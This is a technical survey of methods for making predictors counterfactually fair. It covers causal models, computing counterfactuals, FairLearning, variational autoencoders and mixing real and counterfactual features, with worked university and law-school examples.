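# Methods for making a predictor counterfactually fair

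## What counterfactual fairness asks of a single prediction

A predictor is any formula or trained model that turns facts about a person into an estimate. It is counterfactually fair if it would give the same person the same estimate had they belonged to another group, such as the other sex or another race. This comparison also changes everything about the person that belonging to the other group would have changed. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea for settings like insurance pricing, lending and law-school admission. Past records in these fields can contain discrimination, and a model that learns from them can pass it on.

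Nobody can observe what a person would have been like had they belonged to the other group, so counterfactual fairness requires an explicit causal model of how their characteristics arise.

### The causal model

That account is a causal model, a set of equations that describe how each variable arises from its causes. Causes that don't appear in the data, such as a student's diligence or luck on the day of an exam, are the background variables (U). Nothing in the model causes them, and most methods also assume that they are independent of the protected attribute (A), the characteristic that should make no difference to the prediction. A descendant of A is any variable that A influences, directly or through other variables. If sex affects which school a child attends, and the school affects exam results, then school and exam results are both descendants of sex. X is the set of features a predictor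 may use alongside A, Y is the outcome it estimates, and Ŷ is the estimate.

The mathematics does not determine which attributes the protected set A should include. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, Silva (2024), who co-wrote the original definition, calls this a value judgement that no automated procedure should make.

Take a university that estimates applicants' first-year grades (Y) from their academic preparation (X). A quarter of applicants come from a group with better-funded schools (A = 1, with probability 0.25) and the rest do not (A = 0). An unobserved factor U, roughly diligence, follows a standard normal distribution and is independent of A. Two equations complete the model:

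X = U + 2A

Y = X + U + noise

The noise has mean zero and is independent of everything else. Better schools add two points to preparation, and both preparation and diligence raise grades, so X and Y are both descendants of A. These equations are simple enough to solve by hand. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran simulated tests on equations of this form in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*.

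### Computing a counterfactual

A counterfactual is the value a variable would have had for a particular person if another variable had been different. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard three steps for computing it, which are abduction, action and prediction.

Consider an applicant with A = 0 and X = 1. Abduction infers the background variables from what is known about the person. Since X = U + 2A, this applicant has U = 1. Action changes A to 1 and leaves U unchanged. Prediction then recomputes X from U and the new A, which gives X = 1 + 2 = 3. This counterfactual value is the preparation that the same diligence would have produced in the better-funded schools.

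Zuo, Khalili and Zhang work through the same steps for law students in *Counterfactually Fair Representation* (2023). They model a student's earlier grade-point average as the sum of a constant, a weight times race, a weight times sex, and a personal error term. Subtracting the other terms from the actual average leaves the error term, which serves as U. Adding them back with a different race gives the counterfactual average, which equals the actual average plus the race weight times the change in the race variable.

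A counterfactual is specific to one individual, unlike the effect of an intervention, which describes what would happen across a population. If every applicant had gone to the better-funded schools, preparation would follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. That distribution covers every possible level of diligence. For the applicant above, we can infer diligence from their record, so their counterfactual preparation is exactly 3.

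The first step, abduction, sometimes returns a range of values with probabilities attached instead of a single number. In one of their law-school models, Kusner and colleagues suppose that a hidden quantity, knowledge, influences a student's earlier grades, entrance exam score and first-year grade, each of which also varies randomly. A student's record therefore narrows down their knowledge but doesn't determine it exactly.

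The second step raises a different difficulty because it is unclear what it means to change someone's sex or race. Kaddour and colleagues relay a thought experiment by Kilbertus about an employer who rejects a pregnant applicant. If she were a man, would she have been born male or only perceived as male by the employer, and would she still be pregnant? Kusner and colleagues regard such a change as shorthand for many narrower ones, some of which people can make. For example, researchers who randomise the names on job applications alter only perceived race. This answer is reasonable but incomplete, because the modeller must still decide which set of changes A represents and write equations that match.

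### The definition

In words, a predictor is counterfactually fair if, for any person, changing the protected attribute and letting the change run through the causal model leaves the distribution of that person's prediction as it was. In symbols, for a person with features x and attribute a, the requirement is

P(Ŷₐ(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷₐ′(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible prediction y and every other value a′ that A can take. Ŷₐ(U) is the prediction that results from setting A to a, and Ŷₐ′(U) the prediction from setting it to a′. What stands after the vertical bar is the same on both sides: the real features and the real attribute, which serve only to infer U.

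That shared condition makes the criterion about individuals, since it compares a person with themselves rather than with someone else who has the same features. Suppose two applicants both have X = 1, one with A = 0 and the other with A = 1. The first has U = 1, while the second reached the same preparation with two points of help from better schools and so has U = −1. A counterfactually fair predictor may give these two applicants different estimates, and it will do so if it rewards diligence.

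The requirement also applies to the prediction, not the outcome. In the A = 1 world, the applicant with U = 1 would have earned grades two points higher on average, and a fair predictor has to disregard that difference. Kusner and colleagues defend this with the case of loan default. If members of one group default more often because employers discriminate against them, default rates reflect a disadvantage outside the borrowers' control, and a lender should not base its decisions on it. Silva concedes that this defence faces a serious objection, because the disadvantage persists after admission or after the loan, so a prediction that ignores it may lead people into courses they fail or debts they cannot repay. He replies that institutions could bear more of the losses from failure themselves, for instance through public funds that cover part of a lender's risk. This is an argument about policy,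 and it does not make the prediction more accurate. How much accuracy is lost is one of the main differences between the methods.

The definition rules out any effect of A on the prediction, by whatever route, which can be too strict. In graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, for example, women applied more often to competitive courses, and one might regard the effect of that choice on admission as acceptable. Kusner and colleagues therefore also define a path-dependent version, which rules out only influence along routes judged unfair. The methods compared here are meant to satisfy the full version unless a source states otherwise.

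### Exact recovery and the prediction gap

The definition becomes much simpler if features and attribute together pin down the background variables, so that each person has one definite counterfactual. The papers call this assumption invertibility; a plainer name is exact recovery. Let gₐ be the equation that turns U into features when A = a. Guldogan, Sarna and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction*, then write a person's counterfactual features as

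x′ = gₐ′(gₐ⁻¹(x))

which means working back from the real features to U under the real attribute, then forward to new features under the other one. A function or trained model that carries out this conversion is a counterfactual generator. For the university it amounts to adding 2 to X for applicants with A = 0 and subtracting 2 for applicants with A = 1.

Now take a point predictor f, one that outputs a single number or class probability and uses no randomness of its own. Under exact recovery only one value of U is compatible with x and a. The left side of the definition therefore puts all its probability on one number, f(x, a), and the right side puts all of it on f(x′, a′). Two such distributions are equal only if the numbers are equal, so the definition reduces to

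f(x, a) = f(x′, a′)

for every person, apart from cases of probability zero. Zhou and colleagues prove this as a lemma. It also removes a distinction that matters elsewhere. Kusner and colleagues considered a stricter criterion, under which the two predictions must coincide with certainty and not just in distribution. A predictor that adds fresh random noise in each world can meet the ordinary definition and fail the strict one, but for a deterministic predictor under exact recovery the two are the same.

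Exact recovery of U is a strong assumption. It fails, for instance, when ability and exam-day luck both feed into a single score, because one number is not enough to determine two unknowns. Zhou and colleagues expect that in practice the features and the attribute only need to carry a lot of information about U. Even when the equations can be solved for U, they may be wrong, and data alone cannot fully confirm them.

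Their lemma also assumes that A and U are independent. The reduction above does not need this assumption, but under it, the counterfactual features of one group have the same distribution as the real features of the other. In the example, applicants with A = 0 have counterfactual preparation U + 2, and applicants with A = 1 have real preparation U + 2. A generator is therefore wrong if its output for one group has a very different distribution from the other group's real data, though a match does not prove that it pairs individuals correctly.

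When the two predictions differ, the natural measure of the violation is the prediction gap, |f(x, a) − f(x′, a′)|. The papers call its average over people the total effect (TE), which is zero exactly when the predictor is counterfactually fair.

The best unconstrained predictor, the most accurate one with no fairness requirement, is the expected outcome given the features and the attribute. In the example, it is X + U, which equals 2X − 2A because U = X − 2A. The applicant with A = 0 and X = 1 receives a prediction of 2. If A were 1, the same applicant's X would be 3 and the prediction would be 4. The gap is 2 for this applicant and, by the same arithmetic, for every other applicant, so the average gap is also 2.

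The size of the gap depends on both the causal model and the predictor. In Kusner and colleagues' law-school model, the fitted weights of sex on earlier grades were 0.93 for men and 1.06 for women, and the weight on the entrance exam was 1.1 for both. Switching a student's sex therefore barely changed the features, and ordinary predictors looked nearly fair with respect to sex, though they were clearly unfair with respect to race. An average can hide a larger gap for some groups, so Zhou and colleagues also define the gap separately for each group.

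A reported gap means little without an accuracy figure beside it. As Zhou and colleagues point out, a predictor that gives everyone the same number has a gap of zero but is useless. For the university, the best constant prediction under squared error is the average grade, 0.5. Its excess risk, meaning its expected loss beyond that of the best unconstrained predictor, is the variance of 2U + 2A, which is 4 + 0.75 = 4.75.

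### Why neither omitting A nor equalising groups is enough

The simplest attempt at fairness, known as fairness through unawareness, is to leave the protected attribute A out of the inputs. It fails because descendants of A still carry its influence into the prediction. In *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) describe software that decides each week which patients receive a call from a live counsellor. Hispanic American patients often report fewer pain conditions, possibly for cultural reasons. Software that relies on reported pain could therefore underestimate their need and withhold calls, even if ethnicity is not an input.

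Omitting A can widen the gap between the actual and counterfactual predictions. If the university fits a least-squares line to preparation alone, the slope is 11/7, or about 1.57. The applicant with X = 1 receives a prediction of about 1.29, and their counterfactual, with X = 3, receives about 4.43. The gap is 3.14, up from 2 for the predictor that uses A, because the −2A term in the best unconstrained predictor cancelled part of the advantage that better schools give to X.

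In some models, using A cancels the advantage completely. Kusner and colleagues give the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents, while members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. Predicting accidents from car colour alone penalises that race. In a linear version of the model, regression on both colour and race recovers aggressiveness and is counterfactually fair. The same would be true for the university if grades depended on diligence alone, since regression on X and A would then give X − 2A, which is U. Because preparation also affects grades, regression on X and A leaves the gap of 2.

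Demographic parity instead compares whole groups, requiring predictions to have the same distribution in each: P(Ŷ | A = 0) = P(Ŷ | A = 1). Zhang and colleagues show what this can miss with an admissions example in which girls face barriers in early schooling. A university could equalise admission rates, and so satisfy demographic parity, by choosing only the women who had met the fewest barriers, but this would fail the other women. In the preparation example, suppose a predictor outputs U for applicants with A = 0 and −U for applicants with A = 1. Both groups receive standard normal predictions, so parity holds exactly, yet an applicant with U = 1 receives 1 in one world and −1 in the other. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, nonetheless argued that the two criteria are basically equivalent, a claim that Silva rejects.

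### Five ways to close the gap

The main strategies act on a predictor's inputs, its training or its outputs. Kusner and colleagues discard every descendant of A from the inputs and predict from what remains, including estimates of U. Zuo and colleagues also act on the inputs, but they keep the descendants. They merge real and counterfactual features through a symmetric function, such as the mean, whose result does not depend on their order, and train on the mixture. Zhou and colleagues act only on the outputs, averaging the real and counterfactual predictions with the group shares as weights, a method best described as plug-in blending. Penalty methods act on training by adding a term to the loss that grows when real and counterfactual versions of a person are treated differently. *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness* (Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues, 2023) builds such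 a term from counterfactuals that neural networks learn. Rank matching acts on the outputs. It finds where a person's prediction ranks among members of their own group with the same U, and replaces it with the weighted average of the predictions at that rank in every group. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026) developed this method for people who have a distribution of possible counterfactual features.

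## Predicting only from what the protected attribute does not cause

If changing the protected attribute A cannot change a predictor's inputs, it cannot change the prediction. Kusner and colleagues state in their Lemma 1 that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it is a function of the non-descendants of A, the variables that A does not influence directly or indirectly.

The proof follows the three steps of computing a counterfactual for a variable W that is not a descendant of A. Abduction infers the background variables U from the person's actual record, so its result does not depend on the value A is set to next. Action sets A. Prediction recomputes only the descendants of A, so it leaves W unchanged. W therefore has the same distribution in both worlds, and so does any function of non-descendants. Nothing in the model causes the background variables, so they are always non-descendants,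 and a predictor may use them in any way.

A non-descendant of A can still be correlated with A. The causes of A are also non-descendants, so a predictor could, oddly, use the race of a person's mother even though the person's own race is protected. Kusner and colleagues reply that the fault would lie in the choice of protected attributes, and that one should normally protect the mother's race as well. Silva later added that the definition itself never required this, and took the blame for a paragraph that had led readers to think it did.

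The lemma's condition is sufficient but not necessary. At the university, the two versions of an applicant always differ by two points of preparation, so a function that repeats every two points, such as sin(πX), gives both the same value even though X is a descendant of A. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) gives a similar example with whole numbers, in which the attribute adds either 0 or 2 to a feature and so never affects whether it is odd or even. The paper also proves that, for almost every causal model in which all variables are discrete, a fair function of the observed features can use only non-descendants of A. If every feature is a descendant, the function must be constant.

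That theorem is about predictors that do not take A as an input. If A is available, X − 2A is a fair function of a descendant, because it equals U. Under exact recovery, every fair point predictor depends on U alone, because fairness requires the same output for all versions of a person, and those versions share only U. Restricting a predictor to non-descendants then limits it no further than fairness already does, provided the modeller can work out U.

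### Three levels of assumption

A predictor of this kind can use more information when the modeller is willing to make stronger assumptions. Kusner and colleagues distinguish three levels of assumptions.

Level 1 uses only observed features that A does not influence. The modeller has to know which features A influences but needs no equations. But race and sex influence so much that few features, if any, qualify. The university observes only preparation, which is a descendant of A, so at level 1 it can only predict a constant 0.5, with an excess risk of 4.75.

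Level 2 adds an unobserved variable, such as a student's knowledge, that influences the observed features with some randomness. The predictor uses the probability distribution of this variable given a person's record. Rank matching, as Generali Lince and colleagues developed it, also starts from this level. Kusner and colleagues ask that the latent variable come from explicit knowledge of the field. Silva makes this point against Rosenblatt and Witter, whose equivalence argument estimates a latent variable from an existing predictor, because one can always construct a number with convenient statistical properties without it being a cause of anything.

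Level 3 assumes deterministic equations, typically of the form "feature = function of its causes + error", and uses the error term as an input to the predictor. The university's equation for preparation has this form, so regressing preparation on A and keeping the residuals gives U exactly.

The best prediction of grades from U is 2U + 0.5, where 0.5 is the average of 2A over all applicants. The applicant with A = 0 and X = 1 has U = 1 in both worlds, so the prediction is 2.5 in both. Predictions are 0.5 too high for applicants with A = 0 and 1.5 too low for those with A = 1. Squaring these errors and weighting them by the group shares gives an excess risk of 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 2.25 = 0.75. No fair point predictor can do better under these equations, since every fair point predictor is a function of U.

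### The FairLearning algorithm

Kusner and colleagues turn the lemma into a procedure called FairLearning. It takes a training set and a finished causal model, and runs as follows:

1. For each person in the training set, draw m values of U from its posterior, the distribution of U given that person's features and attribute. Where no formula exists, Markov chain Monte Carlo supplies the draws, by taking a long series of random steps whose stopping points follow the required distribution.
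2. Copy each person's record m times and attach one draw to each copy.
3. Fit a predictor g to the enlarged data by minimising an ordinary loss, with only U and the observed non-descendants as inputs.

For a new person, the procedure averages g over that person's posterior for U. It uses A to help infer U, but not as an input to g. The draws do not use the outcome Y, because a new person does not have one yet.

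When U can be recovered exactly, its posterior is a single value, and FairLearning gives the university the predictor 2U + 0.5. Sampling matters when U cannot be recovered exactly. Suppose exam-day luck L, also standard normal and independent of everything else, affects preparation, so that X = U + L + 2A, while grades still equal X + U + noise. For the applicant with A = 0 and X = 1, diligence and luck sum to 1, so the posterior for U is normal with mean 0.5 and variance 0.5. Fitting grades to draws from each applicant's posterior gives the predictor 1.5U + 0.5, and averaging it over this applicant's posterior gives a prediction of 1.25.

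A level 3 predictor would use the whole residual, U + L = 1, and predict 1.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 2. Its excess risk is 0.75, compared with 1.875 for FairLearning with the latent variable alone. Luck raises preparation, which raises grades, and A does not cause luck, so the residual contains legitimate information. Using only draws of U loses some of that information.

Averaging over a posterior also weakens the guarantee. Lemma 1 applies to g(U), but the reported average depends on the features and the attribute through the posterior. Suppose records in one group reveal U exactly, while records in the other contain noise with as much variance as U. A person with U = 2 has an estimated U of 2 in the first group but 1 on average in the second, because noise in the record shifts the posterior towards the population mean of 0. The two reported predictions then differ even though g does not take A as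 an input.

### Why A can belong in the formula

Kusner and colleagues' car insurance example shows why inferring U requires A. In the example, the preference for red cars is X = αA + βU and accidents are Y = γU, where A is race and U is aggressive driving. Least-squares regression of Y on X and A gives X the coefficient γ/β and A the coefficient −αγ/β. The A term cancels race's contribution through X, so the prediction is γU.

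With the university's numbers (α = 2, β = γ = 1 and a quarter of drivers in the group A = 1), regression on X alone has a slope of 4/7. Switching a driver's race changes X by 2, so the gap is about 1.14. Regression on both X and A has no gap, and it is also more accurate, with an excess risk of 0 instead of 0.43. Race has no effect on accidents in this example, so the unfairness comes entirely from leaving race out of the regression.

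The cancellation fails when A affects the outcome by another path. In another example from Kusner and colleagues, a city estimates crime from arrest records. Segregated housing links race to neighbourhood, and heavier policing in some neighbourhoods produces more arrests there. Arrests depend directly on neighbourhood, so a regression on race and neighbourhood reproduces that dependence and is unfair. Inferring U first and then fitting the outcome to U alone avoids this problem.

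A coefficient on A is therefore not evidence of discrimination. In Silva's example, a performance measure is X = −A + U, so belonging to the group A = 1 lowers it by one point. The fair predictor is U, which equals X + A. Adding A appears to give that group a bonus, but it only restores the point that group membership removed.

The same reasoning applies to an objection that Silva takes from Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic. They argued that if an exceptional law school applicant had a disability that halved the hours they could study, a counterfactually fair predictor would treat them as an average applicant without the disability. Silva replies that, of two candidates with equal scores, the one with the disability would have scored at least as well without it. Any predictor that rises with both the real and the counterfactual score must then rate that candidate at least as highly as the other.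 This establishes the direction of the correction, but its size depends on the equation for the disability's effect.

### The law school experiment

Kusner and colleagues tested the approach on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. The task was to predict first-year grades from an earlier grade-point average and an entrance exam score, with race and sex as protected attributes. They trained on 80% of the students and tested on the rest. They could not use Level 1 because they believed race and sex bias the earlier average, the exam score and the first-year grades, which left no observed feature to predict from.

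Their level 2 model is the one with hidden knowledge (K). Given K, race and sex, the earlier average and the first-year grade follow normal distributions, and the exam score follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts. They estimated each student's K with Stan, a program for Bayesian inference, and predicted first-year grades from that estimate. They call this predictor Fair K.

For level 3, they regressed the earlier average and the exam score separately on race and sex, and kept both residuals. Fair Add predicts first-year grades from these residuals. The results below are root mean squared errors (RMSE), so lower is better.

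| Predictor | Inputs | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Both scores, race and sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | Both scores | 0.894 |
| Fair Add | Residuals of both scores | 0.918 |
| Fair K | Inferred knowledge | 0.929 |

Fair Add's error is about 5% higher than the full model's, and Fair K's is about 6% higher. This order matches the university example with luck, where residuals kept more information than an inferred latent variable. Dropping race and sex raised the error by 0.021, nearly half of Fair Add's increase, but did not make the predictor fair.

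These small losses in accuracy may not carry over to other problems, because a fair model has little accuracy to lose if even the full model predicts poorly. When Silva ranked samples of 40 Black students from the same data by a linear regression on all the features, the ranking had little relation to their real first-year grades.

The fairness of Fair K and Fair Add depends on their causal models. Kusner and colleagues simulated counterfactual students to test the full and unaware predictors, but not the two fair ones. In Fair K's model, race multiplies the expected exam score, while in Fair Add's it shifts the score by a fixed amount, so at most one of the models can be correct. If race multiplies the score, subtracting a group average leaves residuals that still depend on race, so Fair Add is not exactly fair.

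Later work has relaxed the assumption that the equations are linear. *FairPFN* (2024), for example, takes the error terms for its level 3 baseline from causal models fitted with random forests.

### Learning the latent variable with a neural network

Fair K requires someone to choose the form of every equation. A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns them from data instead. It consists of two neural networks. The encoder turns a person's record into a normal distribution over a short list of numbers, called the code. The decoder takes a code drawn from that distribution and reconstructs the record. Training adjusts both networks to maximise

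average log-probability of the real record given the code − KL(encoder's distribution, prior)

The first term is high when the decoder reconstructs records well. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another, and the prior is usually a standard normal. This objective is called the evidence lower bound. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) explains that it can never exceed the log-likelihood of the data, and that the encoder approximates the true posterior. A trained encoder can therefore perform the sampling step of FairLearning. *Adversarial Learning for Counterfactual Fairness* (Grari, Lamprier and Detyniecki, 2020) describes this approach as the standard successor to Stan, because it can capture non-linear relations.

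The usual design gives A to the decoder as a separate input, to keep information about A out of the code. Such information would be redundant in the code, and the KL term penalises redundant information. Grari and colleagues report that some still leaks in. Many methods therefore also penalise differences between the groups' code distributions, but too strong a penalty can lead the model to stop using the code.

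*Disentangled Representation with Causal Constraints for Counterfactual Fairness* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduces CF-VAE, a VAE that produces inputs for any later predictor. It encodes the protected attributes and the other features separately. Experts supply a small graph of causal links between broad concepts, for instance that intelligence influences career. A matrix built from this graph mixes the feature codes. One penalty keeps the feature codes independent of each other before the mixing, and another pushes the mixed codes towards zero cosine similarity with the code for the protected attributes. The predictor uses only the mixed feature codes.

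On the law school data, linear regression on these codes had an RMSE of 0.931, compared with 0.865 for a model with all the features. Fair K had a similar RMSE of 0.929, although Xu and colleagues split the data differently. On census records of 45,222 people, logistic regression on the codes predicted whether income exceeded $50,000 with 80.1% accuracy, compared with 80.2% with all the features. The expert graph appears to help. In linear regression on synthetic data, the version without it had an RMSE of 0.125, adding the graph and the independence penalty lowered this to 0.109, and the full model reached 0.078.

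The fairness claim is weaker because Xu and colleagues apply Lemma 1 to the codes by assuming that perfect learning makes them non-descendants of A. The encoder computes the codes from the features alone, and some of those features are descendants of A. In the university example, such an encoder would receive X = 1 for one version of the applicant and X = 3 for the other, and would normally return different codes. Without A, it also could not distinguish an applicant with X = 1 and U = 1 in one group from an applicant with X = 1 and U = −1 in the other. Grari and colleagues argue more generally that leaving A out of the encoder amounts to assuming that A carries no further information about U once the features and the outcome are known, which is usually wrong. Kusner and colleagues had raised a related objection to an earlier autoencoder that pushed the latent variable towards the same distribution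 in every group for people with the same features. They called this neither necessary nor sufficient for counterfactual fairness.

Xu and colleagues flip a person's recorded race and sex, leave the other features unchanged, and measure how far the prediction moves. Because the other features stay fixed, this test cannot detect the influence of race through grades and exam results. For linear regression on the law school data, the score fell from 0.660 with all the features to 0.013 with CF-VAE. But a predictor that used the raw exam score and earlier average without race or sex would score exactly zero, even though this is only fairness through unawareness.

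### What a poor latent variable costs

A latent variable can omit information about the outcome, which lowers accuracy, or retain information about A, which can raise it. Suppose the university's code is U plus an independent error with the same variance as U. Predictions remain fair as long as that error would be the same in both worlds, but the excess risk rises from 0.75 to 2.75. If the code is instead U + 0.5A, it includes a quarter of the schools' two-point advantage. The gap becomes about 1.04, more than half that of the best unconstrained predictor, but the excess risk falls to about 0.18, so a modeller who compared the two codes only on accuracy would choose this one.

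Forcing the code to be independent of A can discard usable information, because Lemma 1 allows inputs that are correlated with A as long as A does not cause them. *Counterfactual Fairness with Disentangled Causal Effect Variational Autoencoder* (2020) splits the latent variable into one part that is independent of A and another that is correlated with A but not caused by it. The method keeps the correlated part when it generates counterfactuals, so it preserves more of the original information.

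A code that is independent of A can still be the wrong one. Ma and colleagues object that the latent variables in existing VAE methods are not identifiable, meaning that the data do not determine which latent variables are the true ones. For example, the code could be the sign-flipped predictor that met demographic parity, which equals U for applicants with A = 0 and −U for the rest. A decoder that receives A can reverse the sign and reconstruct preparation just as well, so the evidence lower bound is the same as for the correct code. But the best linear prediction from this code is the code plus 0.5, which gives the applicant with U = 1 a prediction of 1.5 in the world where A = 0 and −0.5 in the world where A = 1.

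## Training on a mix of the real and counterfactual features

A predictor that uses only variables that A does not cause depends heavily on its estimate of U. If that estimate is poor, the predictor misses information about the outcome that the descendants of A contain. Zuo and colleagues use the descendants too, by mixing each person's real and counterfactual features into inputs that are the same for the real person and all their counterfactual versions.

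### Building the inputs

The method needs a causal model and a symmetric function s. For a person with features x and attribute a, it runs as follows:

1. Draw a value u of the background variables from their distribution given x and a. Under exact recovery only one value is possible.
2. For every other value of the attribute, put u and that value into the equations of the causal model to generate counterfactual features.
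3. Apply s to the real and counterfactual features together. Zuo and colleagues use the mean in their experiments.
4. Append u. The result is the representation R = [s(x, x′, …), u].

A model f then learns to predict the real outcomes Y from R by minimising an ordinary loss. For a new person, the procedure repeats all four steps and outputs f(R), so it needs both the causal model and the person's attribute at prediction time. Each additional value of the attribute adds one counterfactual per person. For example, protecting sex and five racial categories together requires nine.

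The university applicant with A = 0 and X = 1 has U = 1 and counterfactual preparation of 3. The mean of the real and counterfactual preparation is 2, so the representation is (2, 1). With A = 1, the same applicant would have real preparation of 3 and counterfactual preparation of 1, which again gives (2, 1). The other applicant with X = 1, who attended a better-funded school, has U = −1 and counterfactual preparation of −1. This gives (0, −1), so the model can still distinguish the two applicants.

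In Zuo and colleagues' law school model, changing race or sex shifts both the earlier average and the exam score by fixed amounts. Suppose, with made-up weights, that changing race from 0 to 1 adds 0.3 to the average and 5 to the score, while changing sex from 0 to 1 adds 0.1 and 1. A student coded 0 on both attributes, with an average of 3.0 and a score of 30, has three counterfactual versions: (3.3, 35), (3.1, 31) and (3.4, 36). The mean of these and the real version is (3.2, 33), and it stays the same whichever of the four is real.

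### Why every model trained on it is fair

The proof assumes exact recovery. Let gₐ again be the equation that turns U into features when A = a. A person with background variables u has real features gₐ(u) and counterfactual features gₐ′(u). Had their attribute been a′, the two feature vectors would have swapped roles. A symmetric function gives the same output after the swap, and u is the same in both worlds, so R is unchanged, and so is f(R) for any f. The argument extends to any number of attribute values. Guldogan and colleagues prove the property in this form, though they apply it to the scores from which they build sets of possible outcomes.

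Training therefore needs no fairness constraint, because every setting of the model's weights gives a fair predictor. Nobody has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap. The model f can be a linear regression, a random forest or a neural network.

The proof fails if the combination gives more weight to the real features than to the counterfactual ones. For example, weighting real preparation by 0.9 and counterfactual preparation by 0.1 gives the first applicant 1.2 in the world where A = 0 and 2.8 in the world where A = 1. Unequal weights still work if each is tied to a value of A. With 0.75 on the A = 0 version and 0.25 on the A = 1 version, the result is 1.5 in both worlds.

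One can also list the versions in order of the attribute value instead of combining them, which gives this applicant (1, 3) in both worlds. *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses such lists for programs that make repeated decisions about the same person, and proves that any decision rule based on them is fair. Zhang and colleagues keep the lists and relax the assumptions needed to generate them. A list can preserve information that a mean loses. If a feature equalled U in one group and −U in the other, its mean would be zero for everyone, while the list would be (U, −U). Zuo and colleagues' representation avoids this loss because it also includes u.

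The paper's theorem also covers cases where a person's record leaves several values of U possible. For a fixed value u, R does not change with A, and the proof then averages over the values of u that are possible given the real record. But a program given the counterfactual record would draw u based on that record instead. As with FairLearning, if one group's records reveal U less precisely than the other's, the draws differ between the real and counterfactual worlds, and so do the representations.

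The guarantee holds for a working program only if U can be recovered exactly from a person's record, or at least if the person's real and counterfactual records imply the same distribution of U. Wang and colleagues assume exact recovery. They note that without it, a person's counterfactual features would be random even given their full record, so a decision rule that used those features would not be well defined.

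### When the mean adds something to U

When U is recovered exactly, the real and counterfactual features are all functions of U, so combining them adds no information beyond U. In the university example, the mean of the real and counterfactual features is always U + 1, so a regression on the mean and U predicts 2U + 0.5, the same as a regression on U alone. The applicant with U = 1 again receives 2.5, and the excess risk is again 0.75. In the law school equations, the mean of each score is its error term plus a constant, so linear regression on the representation would make the same predictions as Kusner and colleagues' Fair Add, which uses the error terms directly.

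Zuo and colleagues say the method is more accurate because it uses all the available features. This can be true only if the model is too simple to reconstruct the features from U, or if the estimate of U has lost information.

Their simulated data illustrate the problem of a simple model. The equations are

X = sin(U₁) + cos(A × U₂) + A + 0.1

Y = 0.2X² + 1.2X + 0.2

with 3,000 simulated people, 40% of them in the group A = 1, and the true equations available to every method. Linear regression on U₁ and U₂ had a mean squared error of 0.787. Adding the mean of the real and counterfactual features lowered the error to 0.474, and the gap was zero in both cases. A straight line in U₂ cannot follow a cosine, but the mean already contains one, since it works out as sin(U₁) + cos(U₂)/2 + 1.1. No fair predictor could get much lower. The two versions of a person usually have different outcomes but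 must receive the same prediction, which under these equations costs at least 0.45. A flexible model could in principle get equally close from U alone.

On the same data, Zuo and colleagues also added counterfactual people to the training set as extra rows. The error fell to 0.347, but the average gap was 0.54. A model trained this way still receives only a new person's real features, so nothing forces its predictions for that person and their counterfactual to agree.

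Guldogan and colleagues repeated the simulation with the mean but not U. They also added noise to the outcome, which raised every method's error by about 0.36. Linear regression had an error of 0.832 when predicting from the mean and 1.112 when predicting from U. Without the noise, the error from the mean would be about 0.47, almost the same as Zuo and colleagues' result with both inputs, so the mean seems to account for nearly all of the improvement.

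The advantage disappears when the equations for the features are linear. Guldogan and colleagues fitted linear equations to the law school data, with race as the protected attribute, and found an error of 0.827 when predicting from the mean and 0.829 when predicting from U. In a simulated task with ten classes, A shifts the features equally far in opposite directions for the two groups. These shifts cancel in the mean, leaving a linear recoding of U, and both inputs gave an accuracy of 58.9%.

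The mean has a different advantage when the estimate of U is poor, because half of the mean comes from the real features. In the earlier example, the estimate of diligence was U + e, where e is an independent error with the same variance as U, and its excess risk was 2.75. A generator that starts from this estimate passes e on to the counterfactual preparation. The real preparation doesn't contain e, so the mean is U + 1 + e/2. Predicting from the mean alone lowers the excess risk to 1.55.

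With both inputs, a linear model can remove the error completely, because twice the mean minus the estimate equals U + 2. The excess risk then returns to 0.75. Removing all of the error depends on the university example's simple equations, but the mean also helped in the ten-class task. When Guldogan and colleagues added noise to U in that task, accuracy fell to 51.2% for the predictor that used U and only to 56.3% for the one that used the mean.

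The mean can also be used without an estimate of U. Guldogan and colleagues predicted 28 professions from about 393,000 online biographies, with gender as the protected attribute. They converted each text into a list of numbers, split the list into a part aligned with gender and a part independent of it, and flipped the first part to create the counterfactual. Logistic regression was 79.9% accurate on the mean, compared with 80.1% without a fairness requirement, and its average gap fell from 0.094 to zero. This zero is weak evidence of fairness, since the same flipping procedure produced both the inputs and the counterfactuals used to test them. The flipped list also may not represent how the person's biography would really have read.

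### Leaving acceptable routes open

The method also has a version for path-dependent counterfactual fairness. This criterion requires the prediction to stay the same when A changes but the features that lie on no unfair path keep their real values. For this version, Zuo and colleagues hold those features fixed when they generate counterfactuals, and apply the symmetric function only to the remaining features.

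In an example with two features, X₁ and X₂, only the path from A through X₂ is unfair. The counterfactual value x′₂ is computed from the equation for X₂, using the other value of A, the real x₁ and the same u. The representation is [x₁, s(x₂, x′₂), u].

Suppose the university also records how many advanced courses an applicant chose (X₁) and regards that choice as an acceptable influence. Let X₁ = U₁ + A and preparation X₂ = X₁ + U₂ + 2A. An applicant with A = 0 and U₁ = U₂ = 1 has X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 2. Changing A to 1 while keeping X₁ at 1 raises X₂ to 4, so the representation contains the real X₁ of 1 and the mean of the two preparation values, 3. The full version of the method would also change X₁ to 2, which would raise counterfactual preparation to 5 and give means of 1.5 for X₁ and 3.5 for X₂.

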